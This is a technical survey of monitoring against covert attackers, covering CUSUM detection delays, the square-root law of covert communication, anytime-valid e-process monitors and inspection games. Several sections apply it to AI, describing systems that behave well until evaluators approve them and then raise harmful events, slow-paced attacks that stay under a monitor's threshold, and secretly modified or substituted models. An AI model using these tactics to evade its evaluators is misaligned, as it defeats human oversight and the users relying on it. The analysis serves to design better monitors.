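In practice an attacker might learn γ by watching the monitor. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a study of hidden radio transmissions, gives the example of a monitor that jams the channel after every alarm. The hidden party can record when the jamming occurs and use those times to estimate the mean time between false alarms.

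Ramtin and colleagues' model has continuous monitoring, with noise that accumulates a standard deviation of 1 over one period. Two exact formulas then describe CUSUM:

mean time to a false alarm = (2/μ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

mean detection delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1)

The monitor sets *h* so that the first expression equals γ. Putting that *h* into the second gives the delay, and multiplying the delay by μ gives the damage before detection. For γ = 10,000 the results are as follows.

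| Pace μ | γμ² | Threshold *h* | Mean delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.01 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.035 | 12 | 2.24 | 2,193 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.86 | 5,637 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9,366 | 9 |

An attacker who slows from a pace of 1 to 0.035 does five times as much damage. Slowing further reduces the damage, and at 0.001 the attacker does less than at 1.

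Ramtin and colleagues prove that there are three regimes as γ grows, and that the product γμ² determines which one applies:

- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) log(γμ²). CUSUM still works, and the delay is a vanishing fraction of γ.
- If γμ² settles at a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. At γμ² = 1 the fraction is 56%.
- If γμ² shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself. The alarm then comes at about the time when a false alarm would have come anyway.

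They call an attacker "covert" in the second and third regimes because a monitor whose detection delay is comparable to its mean time between false alarms is hardly detecting anything.

The damage peaks in the second regime, at a pace of order 1/√γ, and the peak is of order √γ. A rough argument shows why. At a fast pace, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/μ², so halving the pace quadruples the delay and about doubles the damage. At a very slow pace, a false alarm ends the attack after about γ periods, so halving the pace halves the damage. As the pace slows, the damage therefore rises until 1/μ² is comparable to γ, then falls.

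In numerical calculations, the attacker does the most damage, about 0.77√γ, at a pace of about 3.3/√γ. The alarm then comes after 0.23γ checks on average. For γ = 10,000, the attacker takes 0.033 units per check and does 77 units of damage. With one check a minute, the attack would last 39 hours on average. An attacker who took 1 unit a minute would be caught after a quarter of an hour.

Making false alarms rarer therefore does much more harm than the classical result suggests. Raising γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds nine periods to the delay in detecting a fixed shift of 1, but it raises the damage from the best slow attack tenfold, from 77 to 768. Halving this damage by lowering γ means accepting four times as many false alarms. Halving the measurement noise also halves the damage, without adding false alarms.

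### Why a real monitor does no better

The figures above overstate how well a real monitor would do, because a real monitor would have to guess the attacker's pace. Both the threshold and the weight that CUSUM gives each signal depend on μ, so the calculation assumes that the monitor knows the pace and is uncertain only about the starting time.

The usual criterion for comparing rules is the expected delay in the worst case. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a known shift, CUSUM has the shortest such delay among all rules with a mean time between false alarms of at least γ. The worst case for CUSUM is an attack that starts when the score is zero. An attacker facing any other monitor with γ = 10,000 will therefore also do at least 77 units of damage on average if the attack starts at the worst moment for that monitor.

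Huang and colleagues found that hiding from a CUSUM is easier soon after it starts, before noise has had time to lift the score above zero. Such a moment may not be hard to find. They assume that the monitor restarts its detector after dealing with each alarm, and that the hidden party can sense the response and begin afterwards.

A monitor that guesses the wrong pace does considerably worse. Suppose it has tuned its CUSUM to a shift of 1 and the attacker knows this. The table below compares this monitor with two others, all with γ = 10,000, when the attacker chooses the best steady pace against each.

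| Monitor | Attacker's best pace | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each signal | 0.27 | about 960 |
| CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 | 0.08 | about 290 |
| CUSUM tuned to the attacker's actual pace | 0.033 | 77 |

Even a badly tuned CUSUM cuts the damage to less than a third of what separate thresholds allow, but its advantage against a strategic attacker shrinks as false alarms become rarer. If γ rises to 1,000,000, the best attack on the CUSUM tuned to 1 does nearly sixty times as much damage as before, while the best attack on the correctly tuned one does ten times as much.

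To describe the mechanism behind such attacks, Kurt and colleagues look for a steady attack that most closely resembles the expected one without making the score rise on average. For normally distributed signals, the solution includes a shift halfway between normal operation and the expected attack, so against a CUSUM tuned to 1 the attacker would use 0.5. The score then has no upward trend, but noise still carries it to the threshold after about 73 periods, by which time the attacker has done 36 units of damage. An attacker who wants to maximize damage does much better by going slower, at 0.08, where the score tends to fall.

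The monitor can hedge by running several CUSUMs tuned to different paces, or by using tests that mix over many possible rates. Each added test uses up part of the allowance for false alarms. Huang and colleagues note that a separate threshold requires no knowledge of the hidden signal's strength, but the table shows how much worse it can perform.

None of this work fully solves the game. Ramtin and colleagues assume that the attacker moves first and the monitor replies with the ideal detector, which gives a lower limit on the damage. Huang and colleagues pose a related problem for radio, in which the hidden party anticipates the monitor's best detector for every combination of strength and duration. They could not solve it because the best detector was unknown for transmissions longer than one reading.

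### From continuous monitoring to separate checks

Most monitors check at intervals, so their score changes once per period and usually jumps past the threshold, whereas a continuously watched score reaches it exactly. This overshoot makes the two formulas only approximations, and engineers had used them as such for decades.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that the approximations become exact as the attack weakens, which is the case that matters here. Each signal then changes the score less, so the overshoot shrinks to zero. The general formulas replace μ²/2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence one signal provides for telling two distributions apart. The three regimes are the same, and γ times the divergence determines which one applies.

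The paper checks the proof's conditions for normally and exponentially distributed signals. With normal signals, the attacker may shift the mean, the variance or both. With exponential signals, which often describe waiting times, the attacker changes the mean by a small percentage. Damage again peaks at order √γ in both cases, whether it is measured as the total shift in the mean or, for a radio transmitter, as the total power added to the noise. The result therefore does not depend on the signal being normally distributed, but the monitor must know exactly how the signal behaves without an attack.

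### The square-root law of covert communication

The idea of an attacker who hides in the noise comes from radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012), Bash, Goeckel and Towsley asked how much a sender can transmit without a listening warden detecting the transmission. Encryption does not help with this, because a warden can detect an encrypted transmission without being able to read it.

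In their model, the warden takes *n* readings of a noisy channel and then decides whether someone was transmitting. Its performance is measured by the sum of its false-alarm and miss probabilities, which is 1 for a warden that ignores the readings and guesses. The sender wants to keep the sum at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, so that even the best possible test is hardly better than guessing.

Bash and colleagues proved that the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* and no more. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases, either the warden almost certainly detects the sender or the receiver cannot decode the message. The sender and receiver must share a secret codebook in advance, and the sender must know a lower limit on the warden's noise.

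The proof depends on how quickly the warden accumulates evidence. If the sender adds power *P* to noise of power σ², each reading gives the warden evidence of about *P*²/(4σ⁴), measured by the same kind of divergence as above. The information sent per reading is proportional to *P* when the power is low, so halving the power halves the information but cuts the evidence to a quarter. To keep the total evidence over *n* readings, *nP*²/(4σ⁴), constant, the sender has to reduce *P* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total information is proportional to *nP*, so it grows as √*n*.

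With noise of power 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows a power of 0.0028 over 10,000 readings and 0.00028 over a million. The total energy rises only about tenfold, from 28 to 283, when the number of readings rises a hundredfold.

The same arithmetic limits the thief who spreads a fixed total over *n* accounting periods. Change detection has no fixed *n*, and γ takes its place. An important difference is that Bash and colleagues' sender has to keep the warden's decisions little better than guesses, whereas Ramtin and colleagues' attacker expects to be caught eventually and cares about what it has done by then.

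In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) extended the square-root law to channels with a finite set of symbols and worked out the exact constants. Their result requires that no mixture of the sender's active symbols looks to the warden exactly like silence. If such a mixture exists, the sender can use it without leaving a statistical trace. For any monitor, then, the square-root limit applies only to conduct that changes the signals the monitor sees.

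Huang and colleagues list other exceptions to the law that researchers have found. The hidden party may be able to send at a steady rate if the warden is unsure how strong its own background noise is, if a third party is jamming the channel, or if the warden doesn't know when the transmission starts. Uncertainty about background noise seems the most worrying of these outside radio. More data does not remove it, just as repeated weighing does not correct a scale that always reads slightly wrong. An attacker who stays within that uncertainty can do damage that grows in proportion to time.

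### Attacks with pauses

CUSUM is designed for attacks that continue once they have begun. Kurt and colleagues point out that an attacker can pause and let the score fall. In their application, an attacker intermittently falsifies electricity meter readings so that operators misjudge the state of the grid.

To keep the average score below a chosen level *h*′, an attacker must attack for no longer than *h*′ divided by the score's average rise per period of attack. The attacker must then pause for longer than *h*′ divided by the score's average fall per quiet period. With normally distributed signals and a shift in the mean, the score rises and falls at the same average speed, so the attacker must be quiet more than half the time.

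For a CUSUM tuned to 1 with γ = 10,000, the threshold is about 8.5. An attacker who wants to keep the average score at or below 4 could attack at full strength for at most eight periods and would then have to pause for at least nine. The attacker could still be detected, because this schedule limits the score only on average and noise can push it over the threshold during an attack.

Pauses offer little to an attacker who can choose any pace, because a steady attack with the same average gives the score the same trend without the peaks at the end of each active phase. Pauses are more useful to an attacker who cannot make its harm arbitrarily small. Suppose anything below 1 unit in a period is worthless to the attacker. A continuous attack at 1 does only 15 units of damage before detection. If the attacker instead acts in one period out of ten, the score rises by 0.5 on average in that period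 and then has nine quiet periods to fall back to zero. This does nearly as much damage as a steady pace of 0.1, which does about 280 units against this CUSUM.

The score's floor at zero prevents a clean record from building up credit, but it also makes this kind of attack possible, because evidence disappears when the score returns to zero. Kurt and colleagues therefore run further tests alongside their main detector. One checks whether measurements still fit the expected distribution, without assuming any particular form of attack.

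Planning such an attack may also be difficult in practice. Their full detector continually estimates the state of the whole grid and the size of the attack, so an attacker would need constant access to every meter to follow its score. They consider this infeasible and expect attackers to plan with simulations instead. They also note that an attacker needs much less knowledge of the system to carry out a steady, very small attack.

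### Deadlines and minimum rates

The √γ result describes an attacker with unlimited patience. At γ = 10,000, the best attack takes about 2,300 periods on average, and many attackers do not have that long. With a deadline, an attack can do no more damage than its pace multiplied by the time available, and no more on average than it would without a deadline. Together, these two limits give the following ceilings, again assuming the monitor knows the pace.

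| Time available | Damage is at most about |
|---|---|
| 10 periods | 13 |
| 100 periods | 33 |
| 1,000 periods | 69 |
| No deadline | 77 |

An attacker with 100 periods would do only about 3 units of damage at the unhurried pace of 0.033, so it has to go several times faster and accept a higher risk. A monitor can impose such a deadline. For example, replacing passwords every 100 periods would more than halve the damage from an attack that depends on a stolen password. A 1,000-period deadline achieves little, because by then a patient attacker has already done most of the damage it could expect to do.

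Attackers who must avoid being caught stop even earlier. In Huang and colleagues' model, the hidden party chooses its power and duration together, and must have, say, a 95% chance of finishing without an alarm. The total it can send rises with γ, but a longer transmission is not always better, whichever of three standard detectors the monitor uses.

Their formula for a separate threshold on each reading shows why. At γ = 500 and with equal noise at both receivers, the best transmission lasts eight or nine readings. It carries more than twice as much information as the best transmission lasting one reading, and about seventeen times as much as one lasting 25. Over 25 readings, false alarms alone use up nearly all of the 5% risk, leaving almost no room for a signal.

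A minimum useful rate limits damage more than a deadline does when the attacker cannot pause. If the attack has to run continuously at a rate of 1 or more, the attacker's best choice is exactly 1. Damage then grows with the logarithm of γ instead of its square root, from 15 units at γ = 10,000 to 24 at γ = 1,000,000, so the monitor can make false alarms very rare and still limit the damage. Whether this protection holds in practice depends on the pauses described above. Rules that make small or interrupted violations worthless, such as a requirement to renew access after every break, would therefore strengthen a CUSUM.

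### Steady pace and uneven harm

Ramtin and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps one pace throughout. Their formulas do not cover an attacker who can see the score and slows down whenever it comes close to the threshold, which would presumably work better. A constant pace is a more reasonable assumption for an attacker who cannot see the score. CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm, after a time of about γ, so the attacker can choose one pace to suit that period. If the attacker had to stay hidden forever, no constant pace would work, because the evidence would grow without limit.

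Lo and Bloch (2026), in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, found something similar with the roles reversed. In their model, the party looking for a change has to send out probes, like a radar, and an eavesdropper tries to notice them. Earlier work on hiding over an unlimited time used signals that fade, but Lo and Bloch's searcher probes with a constant probability that depends on how strict its false-alarm limit is. They proved that no other hidden probing can shorten the detection delay by more, up to terms that become relatively unimportant as the limit tightens. The saving again follows a square-root law, this time in the logarithm of the false-alarm probability.

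The assumption that harm is proportional to μ matters more. Sometimes harm grows faster than the pace of the attack, as when a sudden loss of power overwhelms reserves that could absorb a gradual one. In other cases a slow attack does most of the harm that a fast one would, for instance if the first few pages of a secret document contain everything of value. Let the harm per period be proportional to μ^*k*, where *k* = 1 is the case considered so far. The discrete-time paper by Ramtin and colleagues implies that for any *k* between 0 and 2, the greatest damage is of order γ^(1 − *k*/2) and still occurs at a pace of order 1/√γ.

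| Harm per period grows as | Greatest damage grows as | Effect of a hundredfold increase in γ |
|---|---|---|
| μ^0.5 | γ^0.75 | 32 times the damage |
| μ | γ^0.5 | 10 times the damage |
| μ^1.5 | γ^0.25 | 3 times the damage |

At *k* = 2, going slowly has no advantage because harm grows as fast as the evidence does. The formulas give damage of 2(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1), which rises with the pace. At γ = 10,000, this is about 6 units at a pace of 0.1, 15 at a pace of 1 and 19 at a pace of 3. Such an attacker prefers a burst, so a monitor that lowers its threshold to catch slow attacks accepts more false alarms for little benefit.

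## Waiting until checks end, and tests that never stop

For an attacker who prefers a burst, the best time to act is often just after monitoring ends. Many checks end with an approval, as when a developer tests an AI model before releasing it or a regulator tests a car before allowing its sale. Some cars have contained software that kept emissions low during the official test and let them rise on the road.

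In von Stengel's model, the attacker complies until the inspections run out. An approval makes waiting even easier, because the attacker doesn't have to count inspections or know anything about the test.

### What the attacker gains by waiting

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm such an attacker can do. A system carries out a series of tasks, each of which may end in a harmful event. Even an honest system has harmful events at some rate *p*, and the attacker can raise the rate to *v* whenever it likes. The evaluator watches until it has enough evidence to approve the system, then stops.

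Singh assumes that the attacker can see the approval, that the evaluator cannot withdraw it, and that the attacker can still act afterwards. Until approval, the attacker does nothing, so the evaluator's data follow exactly the same distribution as an honest system's. Let *S*₀ be the number of tasks after which an honest system wins approval, and *n* the number of tasks in all. By waiting, the attacker can expect

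*v* · E[(*n* − *S*₀)₊]

harmful events after approval. E stands for the average, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, because a system that fails to win approval in time has no unchecked tasks. The result holds for every evaluator, including one that adapts its tests as it goes or keeps them secret.

In one of Singh's simulations, an AI model directs robots that share a workspace, and a harmful event is a command that brings them too close together. Singh put the rate of harmful events without an attack at 22.5%. The evaluator keeps a score that rises by 1.87 after a harmless task and falls by 1.36 after a harmful one, and it approves the system once the score reaches 5.08. An honest system passes after about five tasks on average. A system with a steady rate of 88% would pass at most 0.625% of the time. Singh chose 88% for illustration and doesn't propose it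 as a safety standard.

Suppose an attack raises the rate to 90% and there are 20 tasks. An attacker who waits for approval can expect about 13.4 harmful events afterwards. An attacker who keeps a steady pace does best at a rate of about 39%, but is approved less often and can expect only about 4.4 events after approval. Singh proved that no strategy beats waiting against this kind of score if each attack affects only its own task and the attacker can act as often as it likes. Waiting works because doing nothing brings approval as early as possible, and attacking at full strength afterwards produces the most events per task.

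Often an approval covers a set number of later tasks, *H*, whenever it comes. The evaluator must also approve honest systems with a probability of at least 1 − δ, since otherwise it could prevent all harm by approving nothing. Compared with an honest system, the attacker then causes at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − δ)

additional harmful events on average. With *H* = 100, *v* = 0.9, *p* = 0.225 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 100 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 64 extra events. The honest system would have caused about 21 over the same tasks.

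### Why a stricter test does not help

A stricter test can detect smaller differences in behavior, but a waiting attacker behaves just like an honest system until the test is over. So any evaluator that approves 95% of honest systems will also approve this attacker 95% of the time.

Stricter tests also require more tasks. In a second simulated workspace, Singh put the rate without an attack at 45%. To approve a system with that rate at least 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 46% at most 0.625% of the time, an evaluator would need about 22,942 tasks on average. The study allocated 40. The number required falls with the square of the difference between the two rates, but ruling out a rate of 65% still takes about 56 tasks. An evaluator that ran all 22,942 would know a great deal about the system's conduct during the test, but the attacker's gain over the next *H* tasks would be the same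 as before.

Delaying approval reduces the harm only if it leaves fewer unchecked tasks. The evaluator could try to hide when it grants approval, although an AI model in one of Singh's experiments inferred this from noisy hints. Restricting what the system can do after approval would lower *v*. Otherwise, the evaluator has to keep monitoring the system and be able to withdraw approval.

### Checking all the time without more false alarms

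Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If a standard test with a 5% false-alarm probability is rerun on all the data so far after every new batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% over ten batches and 37% over a hundred. Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result looks significant. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more.

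CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur but will almost certainly raise one eventually. If an alarm permanently ends a system's approval, a single false alarm is a serious error. Designers may therefore want the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to be at most α, however long monitoring continues.

The monitor can do this by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets all its wealth on every task. The odds are fair if the system is honest, so its wealth then stays the same on average. Suppose the honest rate is 22.5% and the monitor suspects a rate of 45%. A harmful event doubles the monitor's wealth, because it is twice as likely at the suspected rate. A harmless task multiplies the wealth by 0.55/0.775, or about 0.71. The bet is fair because 0.225 × 2 + 0.775 × (0.55/0.775) = 1.

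| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth afterwards | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 32.2 |

The wealth is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the whole record is at the suspected rate than at the honest one. Its logarithm is the CUSUM score without the floor at zero. According to Ramdas and colleagues, no other fair bet makes the wealth grow faster during an attack if the monitor knows both rates.

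The monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that the probability of an honest system ever setting off this alarm is at most α. Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stops betting once it reaches 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the gambler's average wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, but fair bets can't raise the average above the starting wealth. This argument covers the whole run, so the guarantee holds however often the monitor checks.

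Statisticians call a running score of this kind an e-process. By definition, it never falls below zero and averages at most 1 under honest behavior, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop. The guarantee still holds if the honest rate is below 22.5%, or varies from task to task without exceeding that, because the bets above then lose money on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same principle to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results.

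### Betting on the wrong rate

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects an attack. Suppose the monitor bets that 88% of tasks end in harm, when the honest rate is 22.5%. Each harmful task multiplies its wealth by 3.9, and each harmless task multiplies it by 0.15. The logarithm of its wealth rises on average only if more than 57.8% of tasks end in harm.

An attacker can stay below that rate indefinitely. At a steady 40%, nearly twice the honest rate, it has at least a 74% chance of never setting off the alarm. An attacker who can follow the monitor's wealth does better by adjusting its pace. Singh calculated that the best such attacker causes 35.2 more harmful events over 100 tasks than the reference rate of 22.5% would. The excess grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

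Waiting also works against this monitor. Over 100 honest tasks, the logarithm of its wealth falls to about −114. If the attacker then causes harm in 90% of tasks, the logarithm rises by only about 1.04 per task, so the alarm would take roughly another 112 tasks. CUSUM would have kept the clean record from delaying the alarm, because its statistic cannot fall below zero.

### Spreading the bets over many rates

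The monitor can divide its initial stake among many rates instead of betting on one. For a run of *H* tasks, Singh's monitor places 1/*H* of the stake on each of *H* evenly spaced rates between the reference rate *p*₀ and 1. It raises the alarm when the combined wealth reaches 1/α, and the system then stops permanently. A sum of fair bets is still fair, so Ville's inequality applies as before.

If *K* is the number of harmful events in the first *t* tasks, up to and including the alarm, Singh proved that for *H* of at least 8

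*K* − *p*₀*t* ≤ √( ½*H*(log(*H*/α) + ε) ) + 1,

where ε = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀) is a small correction. Apart from the logarithm, the excess grows only as the square root of *H*. The table uses *p*₀ = 0.225, *v* = 0.9 and α = 5%.

| Tasks | Excess with no monitoring | Excess when the monitor bets on 88% | Upper limit when it spreads its bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 35 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 675 | about 350 | 74 |
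| 10,000 | 6,750 | about 3,500 | 257 |

The actual excess is lower than the limit. Singh found that the best attacker achieves an excess of 13.7 for 100 tasks and about 19.8 for 200. That is 1.44 times as much, close to the factor of 1.41 we would see if the excess grew with the square root of the number of tasks.

The proof uses the fact that the combined wealth is below 1/α before an alarm, so no single bet can have multiplied its share by more than *H*/α. One of the *H* rates is very close to *K*/*t*, the share of tasks that have ended in harm. The logarithm of that bet's growth is about *t* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *K*/*t* and *p*₀, and by a standard inequality this divergence is at least 2(*K*/*t* − *p*₀)². So 2*t*(*K*/*t* − *p*₀)² is at most about log(*H*/α). Rearranging gives the square root, and the event that sets off the alarm adds the final 1.

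The proof makes no assumptions about probability or the attacker's strategy, so the limit holds for every possible sequence of events, including those produced by an attacker who knows the rule and sees the wealth. In effect, the monitor allows the system a limited amount of excess harm and stops the system when that amount is used up.

This also limits the benefit of waiting. Suppose harmful events occur at exactly the reference rate in the first 100 tasks of a 200-task run. The bound for the whole run is about 31 excess events. An attacker who then raises the rate to 90% adds 0.675 excess events per task, so the alarm comes after at most about 46 more tasks on average. The monitor that bet only on 88% would usually let the attacker continue through all 100 remaining tasks.

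Better tests could improve only the constant and the logarithm in this bound. A thief who spreads a total over many accounting periods can hide an amount proportional to the square root of the number of periods. The same reasoning applies to harmful events, so any monitor that limits false alarms must leave an attacker an excess of order √*H*.

### What the guarantee requires

The monitor must have a trustworthy record of whether each task ended in harm before the next one begins. An attacker who can hide or falsify outcomes escapes the bound. The monitor must also be able to stop the system permanently. An honest system may lose its approval by mistake, with a probability of up to α.

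Singh's bound counts every harmful event the same. An excess of 22 events may be tolerable if each is a minor fault, but a single event could destroy a database or reveal a secret. The bound always allows at least one event, so it does not protect against an attacker who needs only one.

Setting the reference rate accurately is the hardest requirement to meet over a long run. If the rate is below the true honest rate, the limit on false alarms no longer holds, and if it is above, the attacker can fill the gap with extra events. For example, if the true honest rate is 10% and the monitor uses 22.5%, the attacker can add 12.5 events per 100 tasks on top of the square-root bound. Over 10,000 tasks, that is 1,250 events, almost five times the 257 that the bound allows. Measuring honest behavior more accurately would therefore reduce the harm more than a better test would.

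Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, replace the single reference rate with a range. In their example, a simulated agent moves in its intended direction with a probability between 65% and 85%. The monitor's bet multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after an intended move and by 0.4 after a slip. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is 0.995, so the wealth doesn't grow on average at any rate in the range. If wind raises the probability to 95%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 moves. The range makes false alarms less likely when nobody knows the exact rate, but an attacker can act anywhere within it with little risk of detection.

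### Whether the attacker responds to the test

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to people or programs that pursue their own interests, but they differ in how much the attacker can respond. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, test whether players in a repeated game are following an equilibrium. After each round, the monitor compares what a player earned with what another action would have earned. In equilibrium, no other action earns more on average, so the monitor bets that some other action does. Like Singh, they spread the stake over many bets.

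Their attacker doesn't respond to the test but departs from equilibrium in the same way every round, and they leave the reactions of learning players to future work. If another action would have earned the player η more per round on average, detection takes a time of order 1/η². If the harm per round is proportional to η, slower attacks therefore do more total harm before detection, as they do against CUSUM. But unlike CUSUM, a test that will probably never raise a false alarm doesn't eventually cut off the slowest attacks, so only the length of the run limits the harm.

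*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker that does anticipate the test. The attacker replaces an AI model with a modified one and earns a reward for each answer the modified model gives. The monitor tries to detect the change from the answers. The attacker chooses the modification with the highest reward per unit of evidence it gives the monitor, where evidence is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The monitor's best reply is a likelihood-ratio test for that exact modification. When α is very small, neither player can then gain much by changing its strategy alone.

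The equilibrium exists because Harris and colleagues assume that an attacker who takes part without modifying the model loses money. Suppose signals are normally distributed, and in each period the attacker gains μ and pays a cost of 0.1 while the monitor gathers μ²/2 of evidence. The attacker's net gain per unit of evidence is greatest at μ = 0.2. With α = 0.1%, detection then takes about 345 periods, and the attacker does 69 units of damage for a net gain of about 35. Without the cost, the attacker could always gain more by going slower.

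This attacker responds only once, by choosing a modification before the game begins. It keeps that modification throughout, so it can't behave well until approval or slow down as evidence against it builds.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to cover such behavior while still controlling false alarms. Its players agree to choose actions with certain probabilities, test one another's conduct, and stop cooperating forever once the evidence of a deviation is strong enough. A test that is valid at every moment limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, but with it the paper proves only that players can't gain from a constant deviation. A second version, which divides time into batches and tests each one separately, deters deviations of any kind because a clean record in one batch doesn't count in the next. But the chance of a false alarm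 then grows with the number of batches. If it is 1% in each batch, the chance of at least one over 100 batches is 63%.

Singh's monitor limits false alarms and covers attackers who change their behavior at any time. It does this by fixing the number of tasks in advance and limiting the harm, but it does not make honesty the attacker's best choice.

E-processes can also remove the incentive to cheat if they determine how much someone is paid. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates and colleagues made this connection for a company that pays for a drug trial and earns a reward if the drug seems to work. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas let the company stop the trial whenever the results suit it. If the regulator pays at the end, a company with an ineffective drug cannot profit on average, whatever its stopping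 rule, if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

A regulator could also pay in stages. Suppose entry costs 1 million, and the regulator pays 10 million when the evidence first reaches 20 and another 50 million when it first reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, an ineffective drug reaches those levels with probabilities of at most 1/20 and 1/100. Its expected reward is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 million, which is no more than the company paid to enter.

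Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study a provider that may secretly use a cheaper AI model than the customer wants. In their data, the better model succeeds at 61% of tasks and costs 27.03 per attempt, while the cheaper one succeeds at 50% and costs 8.05. If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives one payment with either model, but expects to spend about 44 to earn it with the better model and 16 with the cheaper one. The provider chooses whichever model is more profitable, so this payment rule leads it to use the cheaper one. Velasevic and colleagues proved that the contract with the smallest maximum payment ties the provider's pay to a likelihood ratio between the two models. Under that contract, the provider has no reason to prefer the cheaper model, no matter when the customer leaves.

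## Random or scheduled inspections

The tests in the last three sections use every signal, but many monitors can't check them all. A nuclear inspectorate, for example, can visit each plant only a few times a year. Such a monitor has to decide when to look, what to look at, and how suspicious a case must be before it raises an alarm. It can fix each of these choices in advance or randomize it. Randomizing can help with all three, but under different conditions, and a fixed schedule is sometimes as good as random timing or better.

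### One inspection in three periods

In the smallest interesting version of Dresher's game, the monitor can inspect once in three periods. The attacker wants to commit one violation and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection catches a violation only if both occur in the same period. The attacker gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. If the monitor kept to a known schedule, the attacker would commit the violation in another period and gain 1 for certain.

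The solution starts from the last period and works backwards. If the inspection is still unused in the last period, the monitor uses it and the attacker complies. With two periods left, let *p* be the probability that the monitor inspects now. Violating now is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. Waiting is worth *p*, because the attacker can violate safely in the last period only if the inspection has already been used. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where each is worth 1/3. With three periods left, violating now is again worth 1 − 2*p*, and waiting is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, where each is worth 1/2.

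Overall, the inspection falls in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. Randomizing halves the attacker's gain. The last period is the most likely because the attacker knows it is safe once an inspection has found nothing, which gives the monitor a reason to wait.

Hiding the inspections would help much more. If the attacker couldn't see them, the monitor would choose each period with probability 1/3, and a violation would be worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to the attacker. With a penalty of 4 instead of 1, a violation would be worth 2/3 − 4/3 = −2/3, so the attacker would comply. If the attacker can see the inspections, it can still gain 2/7 under the same penalty by waiting and violating only if the monitor has used up its inspection.

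Commitment also helps the monitor, although von Stengel proved that it doesn't change the schedule. Suppose the penalty is 4 and the monitor loses half as much from a caught violation as from a missed one. Its expected loss is then 0.8 without commitment and 2/7 with it, because under commitment the attacker doesn't violate while the monitor still has its inspection left.

### Thefts of different value

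In von Stengel's extension, the attacker may steal several times and each theft can have a different value. The attacker keeps what it has already taken, and the game ends when the monitor catches it. The penalty is *b* times the value of the theft in progress. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the monitor inspects with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) = Σᵢ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m*−*i*).

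The sum runs from *i* = 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of *n* periods. With *b* = 1 and four inspections for twelve periods, *p* is 29% in the first period. An attacker planning a single theft worth 1 can then expect a gain of 0.42. With one inspection instead of four, the expected gain is 0.85.

The formula for *p* does not include the number of thefts or their values. With three periods, one inspection and *b* = 1, the monitor follows the schedule above in all the following cases.

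| Thefts the attacker plans | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|
| One, worth 1 | 0.50 |
| Two, worth 1 each | 0.75 |
| Two, worth 1 and then 5 | 1.75 |

The attacker's behavior does depend on its plans. It steals in the first period with probability 1/4 if it plans one theft and 5/12 if it plans two of equal value.

The monitor can use this result because the best schedule doesn't depend on the number of successful thefts. After a period without an inspection, the monitor doesn't know whether the attacker stole anything, so it couldn't follow a schedule that did. Von Stengel proved that this independence holds only if the penalty is proportional to the value of the theft in progress. With a flat fine, the same for a trivial theft as for one that completes a bomb, the best schedule depends on past thefts. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive explanation of the independence but found none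 better than the algebra.

### When a violation leaves a trace

In Dresher's game, an inspection one period late finds nothing. But many violations leave evidence that any later inspection can find, such as a broken seal on a container. The outcome then depends on how soon the monitor inspects.

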